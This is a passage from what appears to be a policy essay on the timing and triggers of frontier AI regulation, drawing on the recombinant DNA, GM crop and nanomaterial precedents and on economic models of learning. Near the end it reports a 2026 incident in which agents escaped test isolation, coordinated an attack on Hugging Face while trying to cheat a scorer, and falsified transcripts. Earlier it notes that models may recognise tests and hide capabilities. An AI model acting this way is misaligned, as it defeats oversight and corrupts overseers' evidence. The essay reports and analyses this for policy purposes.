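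Perplexity could miss dangerous models for years if it were used to trigger safety rules, even if halving the speed might be worth a lot to people who want more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models became much more capable. The pattern has since reversed, according to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, reported by Radar Digital. OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, by that estimate, without an equivalent acceleration in capability scores.

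Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful, and quotes a METR researcher who considers it "directionally much better than just compute". This seems right for tracking progress, because perplexity can reflect a jump in pretraining that would not show up in a company's compute figures, though it cannot show how dangerous the finished model is.

### Capability tests and company-level triggers

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements. Companies would report a general capability score for the finished model, test whether it can evade safety monitors, and estimate how much AI is speeding up their own research. Independent auditors inside each company would check the results.

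Tests like these measure the danger more directly than compute or perplexity does. A regulator worried that a model could break into computer systems would like to know how well it does so. But the developer has to build the model before testing it, and by then someone might steal it or the company might already be using it internally.

The results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a bad result brings a model under stricter rules, a company has a reason not to look very hard, as some nanomaterial makers had when they avoided safety tests. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. A general score could also miss a model with one dangerous skill and mediocre results elsewhere.

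Another option is to regulate companies by their size or activities. SB 53 places its heaviest obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Revenue is easy to check, and a rule based on it can cover everything a company builds, including models it never sells. But such a rule could miss a small company that distils a powerful model and cover a large retailer that trains only a harmless sales-forecasting model.

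California tried to avoid burdening the retailer by combining the revenue test with the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology lists both tests in its definition of a "large frontier developer". Requiring both means the law covers fewer companies by mistake, but a company can avoid the heaviest obligations by staying below either threshold. During the bill's passage, legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly.

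Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking what a company does, including how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures could reveal a dangerous project spread across many small training runs. They would be harder than revenue to use as a legal trigger, because somebody has to judge what counts as research by AI.

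| Trigger | When a developer knows the result | How outsiders could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Records of chips and data centres | Efficient or distilled models |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Tests on a shared secret text | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | After training | Independent auditors | Skills that nobody tests or the model hides |
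| Company revenue | Before training | Financial accounts | Powerful models from small companies |

### Which stand-ins are safe to adopt early

The trigger for an early rule should be something people can already measure. The EU adopted its nanomaterial definition before laboratories had agreed on how to count the particles, so the definition's fixed number could not give companies the certainty it was supposed to. Compute is much easier to measure, since developers need to plan it anyway.

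The trigger should also be hard for a company to avoid without reducing the danger. American crop developers could escape the plant-pest test by inserting the same gene with metal particles instead of a bacterium. In 2023 an AI company that stayed below 10²⁶ operations would probably have had to settle for a weaker model, but by 2026 some of Anthropic's best models were below that threshold. A perplexity limit would have the same weakness from the start, because companies can already use reinforcement learning to get around it effectively.

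Most triggers get worse with time, and regulators need to find out when this happens. False inclusion produces complaints, as when scientists protested a court ruling that covered their gene-edited plants, but false exclusion can continue unnoticed. The public learned that many leading Claude models were below California's threshold because Anthropic chose to reveal a figure that AI companies normally keep secret. A rule should therefore require some basic information from developers just below the threshold, so that regulators do not have to rely on voluntary disclosures.

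Officials also need the power to act on what they learn. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold and designate individual models that fall below it. California's bill originally let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the technology department. If the department finds that the threshold misses dangerous models, the legislature will have to amend the law.

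A rule's trigger needs to be more accurate when the rule is more restrictive. If a company only has to register a model and report its test results, wrongly including a model takes up some staff time, so regulators can accept a low compute threshold that covers many harmless models. If the rule stops a company from training or selling a model, the company could lose the product because of a mistake, and a limit based on compute or perplexity alone could still allow a more capable rival model.

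## Whether waiting is worth more than acting

A regulator who has found a workable trigger still has to decide whether to use it now. If she waits, she may learn that the rule is unnecessary, but the harm may also spread. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this kind of choice in decisions about land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should develop land if it cannot undo the development and does not yet know what the land will be worth untouched. Suppose it can dam a valley in the first of two periods or wait until the second. In the second period, the dam will be worth 10 and the untouched valley either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The government will learn which before that period begins.

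If the government had to decide today, it would build the dam, because the dam is worth 10 and the valley is worth 8 on average. If it waits, it can build the dam if the valley turns out to be worthless and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 16, which gives an average of 13. The extra 3 is the option value, and the government should build now only if the dam would earn at least 3 more than the valley in the first period.

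Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of waiting to learn as E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}, where B(1) is the later benefit of developing and B(0) is the later benefit of preserving. The first term is the average benefit of choosing after learning what the benefits are, and the second is the best average benefit of choosing before. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion. The French economist Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" in 1974.

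Fisher stresses that the option has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting and can still act on what she learns. A government that postpones the dam but never studies the valley gains nothing from the delay.

Option value can be a reason to delay a rule, because rules can also be hard to undo. People often treat it as an argument for precaution because the original example was about preserving land. The OECD points out that policy costs may be irreversible when companies have to buy equipment that has only one use. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models both sunk policy costs, which are a reason to wait, and irreversible damage, which is a reason to hurry. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds political inflexibility to the costs of acting and says that these costs often outweigh the irreversibility of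 the damage. This result comes from environmental models and may not hold for a microbe that can reproduce.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, unregulated use does 100 units of harm in each of two periods. A strict rule prevents all the harm, but the lost benefits and paperwork amount to 4 units per period. Before the second period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous. If it is safe, a government that started with the rule tries to lift it, but the rule stays in place with probability L.

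| Expected cost | Strict rule first | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Period one | 4 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Period two, if the danger is real | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 |
| Period two, if it is not | 0.95 × L × 4 = 3.8L | 0 |
| Total | 4.2 + 3.8L | 5.2 |

A regulator should act first with a strict rule if L, the chance that it will fail to lift an unneeded rule, is below about 0.26, and should wait otherwise. The NIH's record on laboratory research suggests a low L, while the European Union's record on modified crops suggests a high one.

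Now suppose that the truth emerges only half the time, whether the government acts or waits. If it emerges, the second period is the same as before. If it doesn't, a government with a rule keeps it, because 4 is still less than the expected harm of 5, while a government that waited keeps waiting and bears that harm. The totals are now 6.1 + 1.9L for the strict rule and 7.6 for waiting, so the strict rule is better as long as L is below about 0.79. Slow evidence strengthens the case for acting first, partly because the government has fewer chances to discover that its rule is unnecessary.

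That result depends partly on the assumption that a government without evidence keeps waiting. If it instead adopted the rule in the second period, waiting would cost 7.1 and the break-even L would fall to about 0.53.

It matters even more whether waiting and acting would yield the same evidence. A strict rule may stop the activity that would produce that evidence, or it may force companies to run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

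| How often the truth emerges | Strict rule first | Waiting | Strict rule is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, on either course | 4.2 + 3.8L | 5.2 | L is below 0.26 |
| Half the time, on either course | 6.1 + 1.9L | 7.6 | L is below 0.79 |
| Half the time under the rule, always without it | 6.1 + 1.9L | 5.2 | Never |
| Always under the rule, half the time without it | 4.2 + 3.8L | 7.6 | L is below 0.89 |

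Waiting can therefore be better than adopting a rule that suppresses evidence, even if the government could repeal the rule overnight. A rule that produces evidence can be worth adopting even if it will probably stay in force after it is no longer needed.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a government that waited can stop the harm as soon as it learns the truth, which Collingridge doubted. Suppose that with probability M the harmful practice has become too entrenched to stop. Waiting then costs 5.2 + 4.8M, because each failure to stop the practice causes harm of 100 instead of requiring a rule that costs 4. If M is one half, the strict rule is better for any L below 0.89. If M is above about 0.58, the strict rule is better even if it is certain to be permanent.

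The 5 per cent also falls, suspiciously conveniently, in the range where the difficulty of repealing a rule affects the choice. With the other numbers unchanged and M at zero, the strict rule is never better if the danger has a probability of 4 per cent or less, and always better above about 7.7 per cent, whatever L is. Nobody at Asilomar could have told a 3 per cent danger from an 8 per cent one. People who argue about lock-in may sometimes actually disagree about how likely the danger is.

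The example also assumes that society can absorb the harm. If the harm might end civilisation, a cautious government would want more protection than a comparison of average outcomes would justify. The example also includes only two choices, although a government can register a product, limit its use or require tests without imposing the full rule. A cheap measure that improved the evidence could be better than either choice.

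Finally, the people who pay for the rule may not be the people it protects. A company bears most of the 4 and may bear very little of the 100, so it can sincerely prefer to wait even when society should act.

### How scientists tested the danger from recombinant DNA

All these calculations depend on somebody finding out the truth. At Asilomar, finding out seemed to require the experiments that people wanted to restrict. Philippe Kourilsky, a French molecular biologist who attended, later asked how anyone could have determined the reality "without taking a minimum of risk" (quoted in Fredrickson).

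Scientists avoided much of this problem by breaking the feared accident into steps. For *E. coli* K-12 to cause an epidemic, it would have to escape, survive in a human gut, spread to other people and make them ill. Researchers could test several of those steps without making the dangerous organism.

About fifty specialists compared the results at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They included experts on infectious disease and gut bacteria, subjects on which Ephraim Anderson had found expertise lacking at Asilomar. In feeding studies, K-12 had usually disappeared from volunteers' guts within days. Researchers had also tried giving it genes that help other strains cause disease, but had failed to make it do so. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

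That left partly open whether K-12 might pass its plasmid to a hardier gut bacterium before dying. Some participants wrote to the NIH that the meeting had not agreed to dismiss this possibility. The guidelines required weakened plasmids for some experiments, which made such a transfer less likely, but the Falmouth conclusion was still narrower than people sometimes assumed.

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH then tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily, causes tumours in newborn rodents and was not known to make people ill. A tiny amount of the virus produces antibodies in a mouse, so the test could detect even a weak infection. In a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the researchers inserted the complete viral DNA into plasmids and phages and grew them in weakened K-12.

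They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then looked for antibodies. The live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in plasmids did not infect the mice by either route. Purified plasmid DNA infected them only if the researchers first cut the viral DNA free. Phages carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Injected phages carrying two copies joined end to end did infect some mice, but far less effectively than the ordinary virus.

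Most scientists found this reassuring, since putting the virus into bacteria had made it much less infectious. Critics replied that the double-copy phages had shown a new route to infection. Both sides were right about the results, but infection by that route needed an injection and an unusual piece of DNA, so it was weak evidence for an accidental epidemic. The experiments also gave little evidence about other dangers, such as a bacterium that made a toxin.

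The team published its results in *Science* in March 1979, a few months after the NIH first relaxed its guidelines and ten months before it relaxed them much further. The NIH therefore based the first relaxation on the Falmouth evidence and similar work, and the polyoma results supported the later ones. Five years had passed since Berg and his colleagues asked for a programme to evaluate the hazards. The precautions themselves caused part of the delay, because they required the test to be done in a type of laboratory that scarcely existed.

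Some reassurance came from research that was not commissioned to test safety. Fredrickson notes that a few scientists at Asilomar already doubted whether bacteria would turn animal genes into proteins, but nobody knew why they might not. In 1977 Philip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who had both attended, separately discovered that genes can contain interruptions which a cell must remove before it can make the protein. Bacteria normally cannot remove them from animal genes, so a random fragment of animal DNA was less likely to produce anything harmful. Researchers could still deliberately supply a version without the interruptions.

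The evidence justified relaxing the rules, but it arrived after some recombinant work had gone ahead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* raises the possibility that the good outcome reflected luck as much as sound assessment. The absence of a disaster cannot show how likely one was. The Falmouth and polyoma evidence is therefore more useful than the clean record, because it came from testing how an accident might happen.

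### Britain's farm-scale trials

Britain tried to settle an argument about genetically modified crops by growing them on a limited scale. Critics feared that herbicide-tolerant crops would let farmers kill so many weeds that insects and birds would lose their food. The government and an industry body agreed to delay growing these crops commercially while scientists investigated.

The main trials began in 2000 and covered beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape. Researchers split roughly 60 to 70 fields for each crop, planting a modified herbicide-tolerant variety in one half and a conventional variety in the other, so that both halves had the same farmer and weather and much the same soil. Then they counted weeds, seeds and insects.

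The first results appeared in October 2003. The modified beet and spring rape had fewer weeds, fewer weed seeds and fewer of some insects, such as butterflies, than the conventional halves. The modified maize had more weeds and more of several kinds of insect. The differences came from the herbicides farmers used with each crop, not from the modification itself. The results for winter rape followed in 2005 and showed fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies in the modified halves.

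The maize result might soon be out of date, because most farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine or related herbicides, which the EU was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that the modified maize would probably keep an advantage, but a smaller one.

The trials answered a specific question in about four years, and the answer differed by crop in a way neither side had expected. In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow the maize, with conditions, and opposed the beet and spring rape if farmers managed them as in the trials. Within weeks Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up trying to sell it, saying the conditions and delays made it uneconomic.

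The trials also faced a version of the Asilomar trap, because the experiment itself released modified pollen, which led protesters to tear up some of the crops. The trials lasted only a few seasons, too short a time for resistant weeds to build up as they did in America. A limited trial is a good way to learn about effects that appear quickly, but a regulator who treats its results as final may miss slower ones.

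### The OECD's work on nanomaterial tests

Scientists first had to find out whether their tests worked on nanomaterials. Laboratories test chemicals using methods that OECD member countries have agreed on, and countries in the OECD's data-sharing system accept one another's results if the laboratory followed those methods. Without an agreed method, a company could pay for an expensive study that a foreign regulator then rejected.

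The OECD's working party on manufactured nanomaterials, set up in 2006, supervised tests of 11 types of material to learn which existing test methods it could keep. Rasmussen and colleagues explain why some failed. For instance, to predict whether a chemical will build up in animals, laboratories measure how it divides itself between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. This works for dissolved chemicals because they settle into a stable balance between the two liquids. The result is meaningless for nanoparticles because they don't reach that balance.

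Cell tests had a similar problem. A dissolved chemical spreads evenly through the liquid around the cells, but particles may clump or sink, and then the researcher does not know how much reached the cells. Molecules in the liquid also coat the particles and change how they behave.

The OECD adopted its first test guideline specific to nanomaterials in 2017, eleven years after setting up the working party. The guideline measures how well particles stay dispersed in water. The OECD also adapted its standard rat inhalation studies for nanomaterials and later added methods for measuring particle size and surface area. In 2025 Rasmussen and colleagues listed methods still under development for measuring how particles move through the body, how quickly they dissolve and how much dust a powder gives off. Regulators had not yet validated most alternatives to animal testing for nanomaterials.

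The nanomaterials work took much longer than the E. coli K-12 studies, largely because scientists had much more to test. They could answer questions about thousands of experiments with a few studies of K-12, but may learn little about one carbon nanotube from studying another.

In the worked example, this is the difference between evidence that always arrives in time and evidence that may not. A government could not have known in 2006 that the tests would take so long, but it could have seen that nobody had agreed on them. That was a reason to adopt cheap precautions that don't require knowing exactly how toxic each particle is, such as limits on workers' exposure.

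### Models in which time alone brings knowledge

Economists have recently built formal models of the same choice for AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and some industries cannot switch back.

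Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem slightly less likely. If μ is the probability people assign to an eventual disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while none occurs. In their illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By this formula, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

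The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage. If half of the industries that use it cannot switch back and the damage is one to five times an industry's output, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 per cent.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for industries where the possible damage is small. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. They suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a temporary ban on use in the most dangerous industries.

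The 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right numbers. They also assume that society cares only about the average harm from a risk, and that nobody can prevent misuse. They note that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent it. Their most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

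### Models in which people learn by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends heavily on that assumption, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology. Using a two-period model, he asks whether the prospect of learning should make a government adopt AI faster or slower in the first period.

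| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A government that is optimistic about AI, meaning it already expects the benefits to exceed the harm, would adopt it even with no prospect of learning more. That prospect gives it a reason to hold some of the AI back. A pessimistic government would otherwise adopt none, but may now allow a little in order to learn.

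The worked example shows why learning by doing can favour speed. If a strict rule reveals nothing, it stays for both periods and costs 8. Waiting to regulate costs 5.2, because one period of free use reveals the truth. The government should therefore allow the technology, even though it expects to lose by doing so in the first period. If the harm is irreversible, however, that period of free use could cost far more than 5.2.

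Gans thinks laboratory tests are least reliable when the effects of AI depend on how people respond. A student who uses AI to write essays may lose motivation, but may also gain a personal tutor over several years. A short trial would probably catch only the loss of motivation. This argument seems right for education and social media. It is less persuasive for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because specialists can test that without releasing the model to everyone.

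In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator that can require a developer to test an AI system on a limited group of users, then decide whether to allow general release or withdraw the system. The aim is to learn by doing without exposing the whole population. British financial regulators have let companies try new products in this way since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues say that people often found it implausible that AI companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks. In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar, releasing its Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group at first.

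They still want the regulator to have the final say, because a developer may honestly believe that its product is safer than everyone else thinks. A tax on expected harm does not solve this, because the regulator cannot set it correctly without knowing what the developer believes. Charging for harm afterwards also fails, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and so releases the product too soon.

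*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability, and finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Which approach works better depends partly on how much developers and regulators differ about the danger. Liability also protects poorly against the largest disasters, because it depends on the company being able to pay.

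Limited testing can also fail, because some harms appear only when many people use a technology. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to society is proportional to the number of users, so a test on a small group can show how much harm a large group would suffer. That might be true of a system that tempts people into fraud, but a system that distorts an election only when half the voters use it would look harmless in the test. Their model does allow for technologies that need a bigger test group before the results are certain, but for some harms that group may have to include most of the country.

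### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company and a regulator learn both as time passes and as the company scales up its technology, which it cannot scale back down. The two sources of knowledge can depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a product and several years have passed, so neither a quick mass release nor a long small trial would reveal it.

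Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. She sets the cap at the pace she would choose if she controlled the technology herself. The company knows at least as much as she does and is keener to expand, so if it goes slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everyone. She therefore does not need to know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case.

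They also consider whether the regulator would keep to her policy later. If she announces a tough limit, she might be tempted to abandon it once the technology has spread, and a company that expects this may change its behaviour to influence her. Of the policies with the best guarantee, the adjustable limit is the only one she would never have reason to replace with a better one, at least if the technology can take only a finite number of levels. It can also account for another benefit of delay that the worked example leaves out, which is that researchers may find a way to make the technology safer.

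This is a stronger argument for provisional rules than a promise to review them, because the regulator's own interests would lead her to keep adjusting the limit. But in the model she can change it as soon as she learns something, with no court to annul her decision, no parliamentary vote to wait for, and no company that profits from the old limit able to delay the new one. In the worked example's terms, L is zero, which it plainly was not for the USDA's crop rules.

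## Whether the precedents apply to frontier AI

The older technologies are a better guide to how governments will act than to the hazards of AI. The time a legislature takes to amend a law depends mostly on the legislature, so the record on crops is probably a fair guide to how long it would take to amend a law on AI. But scientists can find out whether something is dangerous more quickly for some things than for others, and a language model is very unlike a bacterium.

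Frontier AI closely resembles genetic engineering in some ways. Vermeer points out that researchers in both fields have often warned about their own work, and that developers in both look to national and international bodies for guiding principles. He also says that private companies lead both fields, but that description fits the biotechnology of recent decades better than the university research that Berg and his colleagues paused in 1974.

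### How fast AI changes

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

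If that rate continued, models would change a great deal while regulators revised a rule at the speed of earlier revisions.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-month revision cycle | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| The annual review the NIH promised in 1976 | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| The NIH guidelines' first major revision | 30 | 8.3 | About 320 times |
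| The EU's gene-editing reform, from proposal to final vote | 35 | 9.7 | About 840 times |

The table shows how much a technology could change between one version of a rule and the next, but time horizon does not measure danger. A model whose horizon is 320 times longer may be no more dangerous if it only writes longer pieces of harmless software.

The measure is also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. Successive doublings also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

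The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A remaining problem is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

It is more doubtful whether the tests reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But even if horizons doubled only once a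 year, they would grow more than fivefold in 30 months.

AI's rapid development is a good reason not to copy the NIH's schedule, and it strengthens the case for letting officials change the technical parts of a law themselves. It also gives some support to waiting, because a detailed rule may be out of date before companies work out how to comply. A duty to report serious incidents would stay useful longer than a list of permitted training methods.

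### Who would have to hold back

The scientists who followed the 1974 moratorium were mostly academics in a small field, and many depended on NIH grants. A scientist who waited seven months might miss a discovery, but she would not usually lose a market or put her country at a military disadvantage.

Physicists had tried something similar in 1939 and failed. Marc Aidinoff and the historian of science David Kaiser describe the attempt in a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, urged colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because they might help someone build a bomb, but some refused. He then proposed that journals record who had made each discovery but hold back the papers. This was also hard to arrange because nobody could enforce it.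 Soviet physicists noticed that fewer papers were appearing, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to act.

Frontier AI looks more like fission in this respect. Companies compete for customers and investors, and governments see military value in the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Vermeer notes that AI developers promptly ignored it, including many who had signed it. He concludes that a moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless people first agree on the risks, though he thinks an incident that made a catastrophe seem plausible to the public might change that.

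Even biologists have found restraint harder since 1974. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos to make heritable changes. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers knew of his work and did not stop him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. After the announcement, some scientists asked for a global moratorium, but other leading scientists called it unnecessary and unhelpful. More people had a stake in the outcome than in 1974, the commercial interests were larger, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety.

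Most biotechnology companies in the late 1970s followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, which is a more hopeful precedent. But AI companies may have less reason to follow such rules, because training a model they do not fully understand could give them a better product, while a drug company gained nothing from letting a microbe escape. The NIH's main power, the threat to withhold grants, would also have little effect on a company funded by investors.

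These differences make voluntary restraint and conditions on public funding less promising for AI than they were for recombinant DNA, and they strengthen the case for a law that binds every developer in a country. But governments have been slower to correct laws than other kinds of rules, and AI is changing faster than the older technologies did.

### Whether anyone can contain a model

The NIH could relax its rules safely because it had started with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, which worked reasonably well. If a test had gone badly, the NIH could have ordered the researchers to destroy the cultures.

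An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A thief can copy the file perfectly, and a company that publishes it cannot recall the copies. Vermeer, citing the history of encryption, advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends mainly on controlling software or model weights. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, but determined users obtained it anyway, and the government failed to stop free encryption software from spreading. Controls on physical things have worked better, and for AI the obvious thing to control is computer hardware.

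Frontier AI also has no close equivalent of the weakened bacterium. A developer might train a model that lacks a dangerous skill, so that a thief would gain less by stealing it. But someone with the weights might be able to train the skill back in, while a person who carried weakened *E. coli* out of a lab on a shoe could not accidentally restore its ability to survive.

Containment can fail even while the developer has the only copy of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked another company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) then reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside testing environments. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. The restart of research at Asilomar depended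 on people believing that the laboratory was the safe place to learn about recombinant DNA.

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, which no seed company could do with a crop. This makes a hosted model easier to correct than any of the older technologies, provided nobody has stolen it. A model with published weights, however, is about as hard to recall as an escaped organism.

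Hosted models and published weights should not be subject to a single timing rule. With a hosted model, a regulator can let a company release the product, watch what happens and tighten the rules later. With published weights, the regulator has to do most of the checking before release, as the EU's GMO directive required for releases into the environment. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for published weights, at least for models that could do serious harm.

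### What evidence already exists

AI has already caused documented harm, whereas in 1975 no recombinant organism was known to have harmed anyone. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe a US standards agency's tests of nearly 200 facial recognition programs. Nearly all of them made false matches far more often for some groups than for others, at rates more than 100 times higher for West African men than for Eastern European men. American police forces have used such programs with little regulation, and have wrongly arrested several Black men after mistaken matches. These programs are much simpler than frontier AI, but their use shows that a government that waits for evidence may still do little after getting it.

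The July 2026 incident is more relevant to the most capable models. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents it had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

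The tests of *E. coli* K-12 reassured scientists because the early steps of an epidemic turned out to be difficult. The July incident is alarming because AI agents completed several early steps of a loss-of-control scenario. They got around their isolation, cooperated on a large scale and attacked an outside company without their developer noticing. The incident doesn't show that they could have caused a catastrophe or resisted a determined attempt to stop them, but regulators can no longer treat the escape of AI agents from a test as conjecture.

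The investigation was also quick. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about six weeks after the attack, whereas the NIH's mouse experiments with polyoma virus appeared almost five years after scientists asked for research on the hazards. Faster evidence makes frequent revisions to the rules more practical than they were in the 1970s.

The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied a single week of events. They had about 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. Recombinant DNA researchers did not have this problem, because the gut bacteria they studied could not alter their records.

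Companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI chose which dates the outside team would examine and could remove confidential material from the report, although the team said it had disclosed every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The team also admitted some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the published conclusion, which is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as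 they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. By contrast, the NIH team published its polyoma results in *Science*, and critics could use the same data to argue for the opposite conclusion.

Incidents have already caused some harm, which weakens the argument for waiting until harm appears. Because companies are secretive, a regulator who relies on voluntary disclosure will learn only what they are willing to show. This strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure.

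### What exaggerated fears in 1975 can show

The biology of *E. coli* K-12 reassured scientists about recombinant DNA, but it has no bearing on whether an AI agent can break into a computer. This is the first problem with the argument, which people sometimes make, that scientists panicked over recombinant DNA, nothing happened, and fears about AI will turn out the same way.

The tests also concerned accidents, not what a government or terrorist group could do with genetic engineering. Many fears about AI concern deliberate misuse.

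Even a run of false alarms would be weaker evidence that the next feared technology is safe than it seems. Suppose a regulator starts with no idea how often feared technologies prove dangerous, and treats every rate between zero and 100 per cent as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n false alarms and no real ones, the chance that the next is dangerous is 1/(n + 2). If recombinant DNA, modified crops and nanomaterials all count as false alarms, that chance is still one in five. Counting all three is generous, given the resistant weeds and the cancers in rodents.

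That is not an estimate of the danger from AI, because the starting assumption is arbitrary and the technologies differ greatly. But in the earlier worked example on waiting, a strict rule was always the better choice if the chance of danger exceeded about 7.7 per cent. The regulator would need more than eleven false alarms in a row to bring the chance below that figure. Three are far too few, even if they were chosen without bias.

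### How famous cases bias the lessons

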